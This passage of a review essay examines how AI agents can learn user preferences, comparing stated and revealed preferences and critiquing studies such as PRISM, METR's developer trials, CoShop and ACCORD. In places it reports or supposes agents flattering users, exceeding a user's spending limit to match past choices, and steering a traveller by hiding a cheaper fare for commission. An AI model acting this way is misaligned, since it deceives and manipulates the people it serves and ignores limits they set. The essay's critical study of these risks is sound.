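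Requests showed no detectable link with the ratings from the same conversation, although the closest match might be expected there. The search rules also missed about four-fifths of the requests that a human reader found, and only 7% of participants had a detected request for shorter answers, against 24% for longer ones. Still, a request like "keep it shorter" can go straight into an agent's specification, while a statement like "I value helpfulness" is too vague to specify what the agent should do.

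Context also changed people's ratings. In conversations about controversial topics, length counted for 1.68 points more and participants minded refusals less. A single rule about length would therefore suit the same person better in some conversations than in others.

### How much a person's own information helps

Chen and colleagues also tested whether information about a person improves predictions of which answers they will prefer. They started with a general model that used everyone's ratings and ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. They then added different kinds of information and measured the change.

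| Information added to the general model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Comments about length and formatting from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's taste for particular chatbots | +0.13 |
| Stated priorities, matched to perceived qualities | +0.02 |
| Weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
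| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a better general model | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Only the gain from comments had a confidence interval above zero, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of comparisons. Watching people was hardly better than asking them, which is some evidence against Lai and colleagues' advice to learn from behaviour.

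The analysis found lasting differences between people, especially in how they valued length. But estimates of a person's weights from one half of their conversations barely agreed with estimates from the other half, with an average correlation of 0.02. Six conversations are too few to learn one person's weights. An agent that has handled somebody's travel for two years would have far more data.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went back to 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and had them compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the first answer from an ordinary chatbot in 22.0% of trials, from one trained on everybody's PRISM ratings in 28.5%, and from one that also adapted to each person's own ratings in 31.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from other people's ratings. The fourth chatbot, which received a written description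 of the user, was preferred in only 17.7% of trials. The descriptions seem to have done harm, but this chatbot also gave the shortest answers, which explained most of its disadvantage.

When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is an easy test to pass, since people have little reason to reject a sensible statement they wrote themselves. In a harder test, participants would write a new statement before seeing the old one.

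In the same experiment, users' apparent preferences depended heavily on which behaviour was measured. When people rated the four chatbots and said how much they would pay for each, the two measures picked the same favourite 72% of the time. These explicit judgements agreed with behaviour such as which chatbot they spoke to first or how much they typed only 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. People may type a lot because they like a chatbot or because it keeps misunderstanding them, so an agent shouldn't treat a long exchange as approval.

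### How professionals describe their use of AI

In a comparison by Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, people described their work with AI as more collaborative than usage records suggested. An AI interviewer talked to 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation (working on tasks together with it) and 35% as automation (having it do tasks for them). In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, 47% were augmentation and 49% automation, with the rest unclassified.

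The figures are right, but one pair measures shares of people and the other measures shares of tasks. Suppose 65 out of 100 people collaborate with AI on 60% of their tasks, and the other 35 collaborate on 23%. If everyone does the same number of tasks, 47% of all tasks are collaborative. The gap can therefore appear even if everyone correctly describes their main way of working.

The interviews and the conversation records also came from different people. Anthropic found the interviewees through crowdwork platforms, and they may have used any company's AI, while the records came from Claude users. The interviewees were also mostly from Western countries, and Anthropic had reported in September 2025 that people in countries with high adoption automated less. A Western group might therefore collaborate more than Claude users worldwide. Conversation records also miss work done outside the chat.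 If a teacher asks for a lesson plan in one message and then spends an hour rewriting it in a word processor, the record shows only automation.

The benchmark also changed. In its next usage report, Anthropic found that collaborative use had grown to just over half of conversations on its main website. The trade publication PPC Land puts the share at 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. Using the November figure narrows the gap with the interviews from 18 points to 13, even though the interviewees' descriptions of themselves are the same.

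Anthropic acknowledges most of these problems and lists several possible explanations, including that the samples differed and that people use different AI products for different tasks. It also suggests that interviewees may have described how they would like to work rather than how they do. The clearest signs of this gap come from interviewees who noticed it themselves. All 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

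A fair test would compare people's descriptions with their own records. Anthropic (2026) later made such a test possible by linking about 9,700 survey answers to up to 20 of each person's Claude sessions. People who handed over more whole tasks also said that AI could do more of their work unaided, so their answers were somewhat related to their behaviour. Overall, people reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic saw Claude doing in their occupations. However, the first figure is about what AI could do, while the second is about what people use it for and covers whole occupations rather than just the respondents. The report doesn't compare how collaborative people think they are with how collaborative their own sessions were.

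### Should an agent follow choices or statements?

Choices have the advantage of forcing people to make trade-offs. "Price matters most" doesn't specify how much an hour is worth to this traveller, but taking the £520 flight sets at least a lower limit. In a lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two choices predicted later choices as well as a written prompt did. Real choices also have consequences, so people have less room to make themselves look good.

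But people sometimes choose things they would rather not have chosen. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the guest had eaten a bowl of salad instead, refilling it would probably have been right.

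Their model divides a user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the reflective self wants another with probability q. The video also hooks the impulsive self with probability p, and then the user watches the next one whatever the reflective self wants. On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) videos, but the user watches

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

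Say q is 0.8, so the user wants five videos. Suppose each wanted video adds 2 units of value, each unwanted one adds none, and the time spent on any video subtracts 1 unit.

| Chance of being hooked, p | Videos watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

A platform that measured only viewing would conclude that it was improving with each row of the table. In the last row, however, the user would be better off staying away, and in the model the user's reflective self anticipates this and quits. Heavy use can therefore rise steadily and then stop. The platform in the model wants users to be happy but takes their viewing as proof that they are.

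The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones, which won't always be correct. Someone who says they should watch more documentaries may enjoy gossip videos without regret and just think documentaries sound better. Kleinberg and colleagues propose checking behaviour against surveys, for example by asking people how long they meant to stay. If heavier use goes with lower reported value, the platform should rely less on usage. This is sensible, but it means judging choices by what people say, and the wish to look good can distort survey answers too.

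Their other suggestion, which depends less on self-reports, is for a platform to add a pause and see who leaves. If many people stop watching once they have a chance to think, their earlier viewing was probably impulsive. An AI travel agent could run the same test on a traveller who has said "no extras" but approves a £45 seat upgrade every time one appears on the payment screen. The agent could hold the offer until the next morning. If the traveller still wants the upgrade, the "no extras" rule is probably out of date. If they lose interest, the agent should stop offering upgrades at payment.

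Learning from users' choices can also reward the wrong behavior even when users aren't being impulsive in the ordinary sense. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots trained on ratings flattered and agreed with users more, and presented themselves more as companions. Users rated conversations higher when they contained more of these behaviors, even after the researchers controlled for length. The ratings also reflected a stronger preference for specific answers, so they weren't worthless. But an agent that learned from them would flatter users, even though few people would ask for flattery in a specification.

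People may also change their behaviour once they know that a system learns from it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a listener who wants calm music for work but stays longer when the service plays something livelier. If the listener always keeps using the service, it won't switch to calm music. To change what it plays, they have to use it less, even when they would like to listen, so their behaviour no longer shows what they want at that moment. They wouldn't need to do this if the service followed an instruction such as "only calm music until five".

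In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to find out what people would choose on reflection. Young American adults had one minute to scroll through eight real news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

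In later interviews, 20 of the participants built a feed for one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and compared it with a feed that ranked the same posts by popularity. The feeds they built put more trustworthy sources at the top, and participants described them as more satisfying.

This supports users' statements less strongly than it appears to. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with a low-quality kind of post after giving that kind no more than one coin. Splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each 1.25, so one coin is hardly a rejection. By this definition, 34 of the 38 people who reached that stage had a gap. The researchers excluded the other four because they wanted to interview people with a gap, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

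Scrolling for a minute and carefully dividing coins also differ in many ways besides honesty and self-control. People may click on a conspiracy theory to laugh at it, and one participant who liked such a post once then got many more that they didn't want. The final comparison has further problems. Participants judged feeds they had just built themselves, without first using either for a week, and they judged them on behalf of fictional users. Kim and colleagues used fictional users so that participants would be less concerned with looking good, but people may choose worthier news for others than they would read themselves.

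Neither what users say nor what they choose is the right standard in every case. Choices are better evidence about trade-offs when people know what they are getting, have time to think and face options like those the agent will face. A traveller comparing two fares at home meets these conditions fairly well, but someone tapping "accept" on a countdown offer does not. Concrete statements are often the only evidence of things that choices haven't yet revealed, such as a medical need for an aisle seat.

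Some statements set limits on what an agent may do rather than predict what the user will choose. A traveller who tells an agent "Never spend more than £500 without asking me" may book a £520 flight themselves the next day without giving the agent permission to do the same. An agent trained only to match the traveller's choices would learn that £520 is acceptable, and breaking the rule would improve its match rate.

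When what a user says conflicts with what they repeatedly choose, the agent can ask them about it. Lai and colleagues recommend showing people the patterns in their behaviour, partly so that they can hold the system to account. The agent might tell the traveller, "You asked for the cheapest flight, but on eight of your last ten trips you paid more for a shorter connection. Which should I go by?" The reply is still a stated preference, with the usual weaknesses, but it concerns a specific trade-off and the traveller can see the evidence. PRISM-X participants also rated methods that ask people for their preferences or ratings as more acceptable, at an average of 74 out of 100, than methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or personality, which averaged 53.

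## Preferences that form while people use an agent

Comparing what people say with what they choose assumes that they already have a preference. But the traveller who complained about the 14-hour layover may have had no opinion about layovers until the confirmation appeared. The remark "Anyone would pay a bit more to avoid a night in an airport" sounds like a settled view, but the traveller could have come to say it in three ways.

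The traveller's preference may have been unsaid, if they never accept long layovers and would have said so if asked, but didn't think to put it in the request. It may have been hard to put into words, if they reliably turn down exhausting itineraries but couldn't have named a limit in hours. Or it may have been unformed, if they had only ever flown direct and worked out what they thought of an overnight layover when they saw one on the screen.

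A designer can't tell from the complaint which of these happened, because in every case the traveller can now state a view. They would need evidence from before the complaint, or from travellers who saw something different.

| Preference | Asked beforehand for a maximum layover | Choosing between pairs of flights beforehand | After seeing different examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsaid | Names a limit | Choices fit the limit | Limit stays the same |
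| Hard to put into words | Can't name one, or guesses | Choices are consistent | Choices stay much the same |
| Unformed | Can't name one, or guesses | Choices depend on order and wording | Choices depend on the examples |

Each column needs a separate group of travellers, since asking somebody for a limit may lead them to form one. The results would therefore show how common each case is, but not which one applied to this traveller. Old bookings are better evidence for a single person, because somebody who paid extra for short connections on five earlier trips already had the preference before using the agent.

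### When the question shapes the answer

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, instead of recalling one they already had. The main evidence is that people can rank the same options in opposite orders when asked in two ways that should produce the same ranking.

In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet.

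Slovic explains that naming a price draws attention to the amounts at stake and away from the odds, because a price is itself an amount of money. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. In another study, 74% of people chose $1,600 in 18 months over $2,500 in five years, yet 75% put a higher cash value on the later payment.

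Choosing a flight also involves trading money against time. An interviewer who asks "How much extra would you pay for a two-hour layover?" may conclude that the traveller cares mostly about fares, while one who asks the traveller to choose between pairs of flights may conclude that the traveller cares more about time. None of Slovic's examples involves flights, so the size of any such difference is unknown.

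The two bets had the same average value, so a small shift in attention was enough to reverse people's preference between them. Travellers already prefer a two-hour layover to a 14-hour one at the same fare, but they may not know how many pounds an hour saved is worth to them. They might learn this from experience. Economists who set out to discredit preference reversals kept finding them, but later experiments eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who flies twice a month gets a mild version of that training, unlike someone who flies long-haul every few years.

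### Criteria that changed during grading

People who build AI systems ran into the same difficulty when they tried to write down what makes an output good. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues had nine practitioners think aloud while using EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks. They gave a thumbs up or down to outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model OpenAI has since replaced, which had been prompted to pick out well-known names from tweets.

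Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided an answer was acceptable if most of its items were proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. *RubricCraft*, a 2026 paper on grading criteria, cites the finding as its closest precedent.

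The paper concludes that people can't fully settle their criteria before they judge any outputs, but nine people and one task are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The tool also suggested criteria written by another model and prompted people to say why outputs were bad, which could have changed what they wanted. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may never have minded an occasional common noun, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. A traveller who looks through five bookings with terrible layovers might lower their standards in the same way and accept a six-hour wait.

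One participant mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. An analyst checking that person's answers for consistency would have trusted them more because of those grades, even though the grades no longer reflected the person's opinion.

### Attributes that a question can't reach

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) adapts a distinction from economics to help designers tell in advance which preferences they can simply ask about. People can state a preference about a *search* attribute, such as price, without help. They need to see examples before they can state one about an *experience* attribute, as a new flyer might need to see an itinerary with an overnight stop. They need an explanation for a *credence* attribute. For example, a traveller can't have much of a view on "self-transfer" tickets until they learn that the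 second airline may owe them nothing if they miss the connection.

The paper's model of a user, CoPref, starts with a few attributes that the user already has a view on. After each message from the agent, the list grows:

attributes with a view next turn = attributes with a view now + attributes the agent raised in a way that works

Questions work only for search attributes, examples for search and experience attributes, and explanations for search and credence attributes. So if an agent asks a new flyer "How long a layover would you accept?", the question doesn't add layovers to the list of attributes the flyer considers, but showing two itineraries, one with a night in an airport, does.

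To check these assumptions, the researchers asked 25 people about ten attributes of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. Nobody answered all ten questions without help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for explanations. This supports the idea that questions alone aren't enough, but people only had to type an answer into a box and never had to choose a sweater, so some answers may have been guesses. Apart from gender, no attribute fell into the same category for everyone.

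Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which an AI agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns before searching a catalogue and recommending five items. The shopper picks one, and the agent succeeds only if that item is the target, an item that a real person once bought or rated highly.

| Catalogue | Most successful agent | Target among the five items | Shopper picked the target |
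|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | GPT-5.2 | 65% | 56% |
| Films | GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 46% |
| Books | GPT-4.1 mini | 21% | 20% |

The agents' main problem was learning the shopper's preferences through conversation, not searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time on average when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to talk to the shopper. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question, but 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples and explanations for some attributes. The agents asked plenty of questions but almost never explained anything, and their examples tended to repeat what the shopper already knew. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones raised its average success rate from 36% to 46%.

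### What CoShop's shoppers are

A language model simulates every shopper. Its replies are based only on the current list of attributes, which makes the simulation more controlled than one where the model improvises a customer, but the list has some odd contents. The researchers sorted attributes by how often each person's past purchases included them. As a result, the author's name counts as a credence attribute for all 100 simulated readers, so none of them can ask for a book by a favourite novelist, as real readers often do. That rule may partly explain the very low scores for books.

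The target item is also chosen in advance and stays fixed while the shopper gradually discovers its attributes. Although the paper talks about people constructing preferences, this describes finding out what one wants more than making up one's mind. A real shopper might leave with a different jumper and like it better, but CoShop would count that as a failure, and it doesn't measure satisfaction. Its 56% is closest to a match rate, based on one past choice per person. Shoppers in CoShop also never forget or revise a preference, which should make them easier to help than real people.

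### Preferences that appear halfway through a task

*ACCORD* (2026), another test with simulated users, covers a wider range of changes. It has 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios, with four kinds of preference. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested. A score of 1 means the model's purchases or bookings fully satisfied that kind of preference.

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
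|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | The traveller forgets to give dates | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | They'd like a short layover but could accept a long one | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | Their budget is lower than every fare | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | They want a checked bag once the agent shows a fare that includes one | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Agents score well on soft preferences partly because the test gives some credit even for unmet ones. Triggered preferences are those the user hasn't formed yet, and the simulated user mentions them only if the agent brings up the right attribute. The paper calls them the hardest kind in both shopping and travel. That is clearly true in shopping, although the shopping scenarios contain only about 35 of them in total. But in travel, three of the five models did worse on unachievable preferences, where the agent has to tell the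 user that nothing fits and agree on a compromise.

No model satisfied every preference in a scenario more than 30% of the time. This is a demanding standard, because travel scenarios contain about 11 preferences each. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each preference, independently of the others, would meet all 11 only 31% of the time. Telling the models to consider before each step whether they were uncertain about what the user wanted made little difference.

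Like CoShop, *ACCORD* fixes in advance what the simulated user will want. Its simulated traveller always wants a checked bag after seeing a fare that includes one, whereas a real traveller might want the bag only because the agent mentioned it, and then not use it.

### Asking real people over several sessions

Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, observed real users. Their system, Ditto, builds a small app, such as an event planner, on request and marks places where the user might want something different. Some marks contain a question, and others contain alternatives or a gap to fill.

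Twelve people used Ditto for three tasks each. They saw 330 marks and acted on 139 of them. Looking back at the preferences they had expressed, they said that 63% had come to them when they saw the mark and the rest had already been on their minds. They may not have remembered accurately when they first had each thought. In 79% of cases where they acted on a preference, they picked an option that Ditto had offered, perhaps because the options were good or because seeing them narrowed what people considered. One participant said that without seeing the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it." The marks seem to have made that person want something different, as well as offering a way to get it.

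Three of the 12 then used Ditto for their own projects over three or four days, in six or seven sessions each. From the fourth session, the system adapted to a profile of how each person liked to be asked, for example how prominent the marks should be. Several parts of these profiles had settled by the second session, and all three people broadly recognised themselves in their profiles. Their histories helped predict how they would feel about a mark, but barely helped predict whether they would use it.

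People settled on how they wanted to be asked. The 12-person study found little sign that preferences about the apps carried over from one task to the next, though only six pairs of choices were similar enough to compare. If travel works the same way, an agent might quickly learn that someone likes to see three options before booking, but still have to find out on each trip which layovers they'll accept. Three people are too few to be sure of this, and nobody used a version without marks as a comparison.

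There is even less evidence about whether helping people form preferences makes them more satisfied. In Kim, Lee and colleagues' *DiscoverLLM* (2026), 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three chatbots. One chatbot had been trained with rewards for helping simulated users work out what they wanted, often by offering contrasting drafts. Of the people who used it, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the ordinary model with instructions to help people explore. If each group had 25 people, the difference between the trained chatbot and the ordinary model was one person.

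### What interviews miss and critiques add

An interview before anyone uses the agent can collect preferences that people have but haven't stated, if the interviewer asks about the right things. It will miss preferences that people haven't formed yet, and the gap may not be visible in the notes, because a guess such as "Four hours, I suppose" looks the same in a specification as a limit that someone has kept to for years.

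A critique gives people something concrete to react to, which may be one reason why requests such as "keep it shorter" predicted ratings in PRISM better than abstract priorities did. But the example can also shape the preference. The traveller who proposed a four-hour maximum had just seen a 14-hour layover. If the layover had been six hours, they might have said three hours, or not complained at all. The critique records a real opinion in either case, but the designer helped to produce it by choosing the log.

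Asking people to correct an agent's description of them has a similar weakness. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants reviewed a profile that an AI system had written about them. They added to the profile more often than they corrected it, and some were torn about challenging a flattering description. One said: "I'm not *sure* if I am calm and emotionally stable, to be honest." A traveller who reads that they are "adventurous and flexible" may let it stand, and the agent may then treat that as approval to book a flight with a 14-hour layover.

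Designers can reduce these problems by showing users several different cases before writing down any rule. For layovers, they could show itineraries with stops of two, five, nine and 14 hours, at different fares and in random order. They can also note beside each rule what the user had seen before proposing it. From a note like "No more than four hours (said after seeing one 14-hour layover)", whoever maintains the agent can see that the number is provisional and worth asking about again after a few trips. All this takes up time that the agent was supposed to save the user, so it makes most sense for expensive or frequent decisions.

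### Helping or steering

An agent that helps people form preferences can influence which preferences they form. Suppose a travel agent earns commission on expensive flights. It shows a new flyer a flight with a 20-hour layover beside a £700 flight with a short one, and leaves out a £480 flight with a five-hour stop. The traveller sincerely concludes that short layovers are worth a lot of money, and books accordingly from then on. Their later choices would match the specification, and they might be satisfied with them. *DiscoverLLM* acknowledges that users who begin with no direction give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. CoShop and ACCORD can't detect this influence, because the user's preferences in those tests stay the same whatever the agent does.

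There is some evidence that regular use changes preferences, though not from shopping or travel. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI system for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal conversations, the share who would rather discuss personal matters with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. People assigned to non-personal conversations moved towards AI significantly less. The change could mean that people had learned the AI system was a good listener, or that they had drifted into a habit they wouldn't have chosen, and we can't tell which from these figures.

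One reply is that agents can't avoid influencing preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that eliciting a preference always intervenes in how it forms. Even a list sorted by price steers people towards caring about price. This is a good answer to anyone who wants the agent to stay neutral, but it doesn't excuse the agent with the commission. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limits on the influence, including that people should endorse their new preferences on reflection, base them on accurate information and be protected from manipulation.

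The information requirement would rule out hiding the £480 flight, but endorsement is a weaker safeguard. Kanwal and Tran themselves cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. New flyers have such preferences, so they may endorse whatever they booked.

In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can act alone when preferences are explicit, results are easy to check and little is at stake, as with a nonstop return flight for under $500. They think the person should make the final choice when preferences form along the way, as with a dress for a friend's wedding. But "the cheapest flight to Bangkok" sounds as explicit as the request for a nonstop flight, and the agent can't tell from the wording that the traveller has never thought about layovers.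 Making the final choice also gives people limited protection if the agent drew up the shortlist.

Doctors face a similar problem when they help patients choose a treatment. According to Slovic, the philosopher MacLean thinks that doctors who inform a patient also help construct the patient's preferences, and that they should do so consciously but without dominating the patient. MacLean offers no simple rule for how to do this.

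Designers can at least measure how much an agent influences users' preferences. They could randomly vary which itineraries it shows to new flyers, then have everyone choose from the same set of flights a month later. If travellers who saw a 20-hour layover still pay more for short connections than those who saw a five-hour one, the examples had a lasting effect. Designers could then not defend those examples by saying that users like the result, because other examples would have led them to like something else.

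## How to test whether a specification leads to satisfaction

A designer's claim that users like an agent could rest on any of four measurements. Suppose the agent books a £400 flight with a 14-hour layover. If the traveller gives the agent five stars because the search took only two minutes, that is a satisfaction rating. If they use the agent again for their next trip, that is continued use. If they would have picked the same flight from the full list, the booking matches their own choice. If the trip meets a standard set beforehand, such as arriving rested and within budget, it is a good outcome.

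| Measure | How to collect it | How it can be high when the others are low |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | Ask for a score after the booking | The agent was quick, and the traveller hasn't noticed the layover |
| Continued use | Count later bookings | The traveller's employer requires the agent |
| Match with own choice | Have the traveller choose from the same list, without seeing the agent's pick | The traveller always takes the cheapest flight and always regrets it |
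| Good outcome | Compare the trip with a standard set in advance | The agent ignored an instruction and got lucky |

How good an outcome looks depends on where it is measured. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. A company that counted lines of code would rate the tools more highly than one that counted releases.

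### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

Users can be wrong about whether a tool helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced.

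Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task, so their overall impression conflicted with their own records. To estimate the time saved, a developer has to know how long the same task would have taken without AI, and nobody did any task both ways. Each developer completed only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, so a 19% difference would have been hard to notice. Similarly, a traveller can't easily judge whether an agent saved them money unless they can see the fares it rejected.

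After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. They may have kept using it because they wrongly thought it made them faster, or because it made the work easier, as some of them reported. If it did make the work easier, they got a real benefit that measuring completion times doesn't capture.

The slowdown METR measured in 2025 is already a poor guide to current tools. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more) and that 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The true speed-up was probably larger. The 2025 gap between how much developers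 thought AI sped them up and the measured effect is still a useful warning, though it comes from only 16 people.

Nobody knows how large that gap is now. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both can be true, since a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result, which would mean that self-reports depend partly on what people have read.

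A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured the benefit directly instead of asking people to estimate it. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI. A designer comparing two specifications could also give everyone the same task and measure the results.

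### The popular adviser and the profitable delegate

People may also prefer an agent that earns them less. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and earned a bonus based on their gains. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help running on the same model, and decided on every turn whether to use it. The Advisor suggested a move, the Coach commented on the player's own plan, and the Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

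| Kind of help | Players who would choose it for another game | Change in group gains compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | – |

The points are percentages of the largest gain a group could have made. Groups without AI achieved 53.7% of that gain. The Advisor was the most popular choice, though fewer than half of players chose it, but groups did best with the Delegate.

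The Delegate's advantage is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.033, but rose to 0.10 after the researchers corrected for three comparisons. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The main tests also compared each kind of help with those earlier groups, rather than the Delegate with the Advisor.

The figures reported by Zhu and colleagues fit poorly with their explanation for the difference, a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers the Advisor suggested, making 49% of those smaller and 37% larger, while the Delegate's offers went straight to the other players. But accepted offers made with AI help were similar in number and value, with 158 trades worth an average of 3.20 each in Advisor games and 160 worth 3.29 in Delegate games. Offers that players made by themselves differed much more, with 157 trades worth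 an average of 2.68 in Advisor games and 186 worth 3.11 in Delegate games. So nearly nine-tenths of the gap in total gains came from offers made without AI. The Delegate may have shown people what a good offer looked like, or better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand in Delegate games.

The players who preferred the Advisor may have had a good reason. One of them wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Access to the Delegate raised the average player's gains by about 16%, and the average bonus was $4.50, so using it in every game might have earned someone about 70 cents more. That seems a reasonable amount to give up to make one's own decisions. But players were deliberately not told how well the AI played, and some might have chosen differently if they had known. A designer can test this by showing users what each kind of help earned before asking which they prefer.

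### Star ratings from 36,000 sessions

The largest study here measured satisfaction during people's ordinary work. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) collected over 36,000 sessions from about 15,000 users of OpenHands, an AI agent that writes software. Each time the agent stopped working, the chat window invited the user to rate it from one to five stars. Users could ignore the request, and only about 5% of sessions were rated. The average rating was 4.07.

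The researchers randomly varied the agent from one conversation to the next. Switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 raised satisfaction by 5.9%, and switching from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 lowered it by 7.8%. Showing users a list of planned steps raised satisfaction by 3.1%. Having the agent summarise old messages sooner saved money without a detectable loss of satisfaction.

Because there were so few ratings, the researchers also trained a statistical model to predict the missing ones from 15 features of each session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded code to the project. The predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with real ratings, so they explained about 8% of the variation. Three AI models that read the full record and guessed the rating did worse, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23, and tended to give lower ratings than users did.

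Adding the predicted ratings reportedly narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40% on average, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.29 between predicted and real ratings. Under the method's formula, even unlimited predicted ratings can shrink an interval only to √(1 − r²) of its original width, where r is that correlation. For r = 0.29, the reduction is at most about 4%. A 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. The model may have been predicting ratings that were in its training data, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The finding about plans needs particular caution because it was statistically significant only with the predicted ratings included.

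The people who gave ratings sent more messages than those who didn't. If people who quit after one bad answer rarely leave a rating, the average is too high. This bias wouldn't matter much when comparing two versions of the agent if both lost the same kinds of users, but a worse version might drive more users away before they rate it.

Users' behaviour was also ambiguous. They sent 32% fewer messages in rated sessions with GPT-5, and Chen and colleagues suggest that users were giving up early. GPT-5's lower ratings support this, but without them the drop could have meant that GPT-5 needed less help.

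Scores on standard tests did not reliably predict satisfaction. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding and office benchmarks, but users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven matching kinds of task. Some of these comparisons used only a few dozen ratings, so the exact pattern may be partly due to chance. There is a similar gap with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

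### Simulated users and model judges

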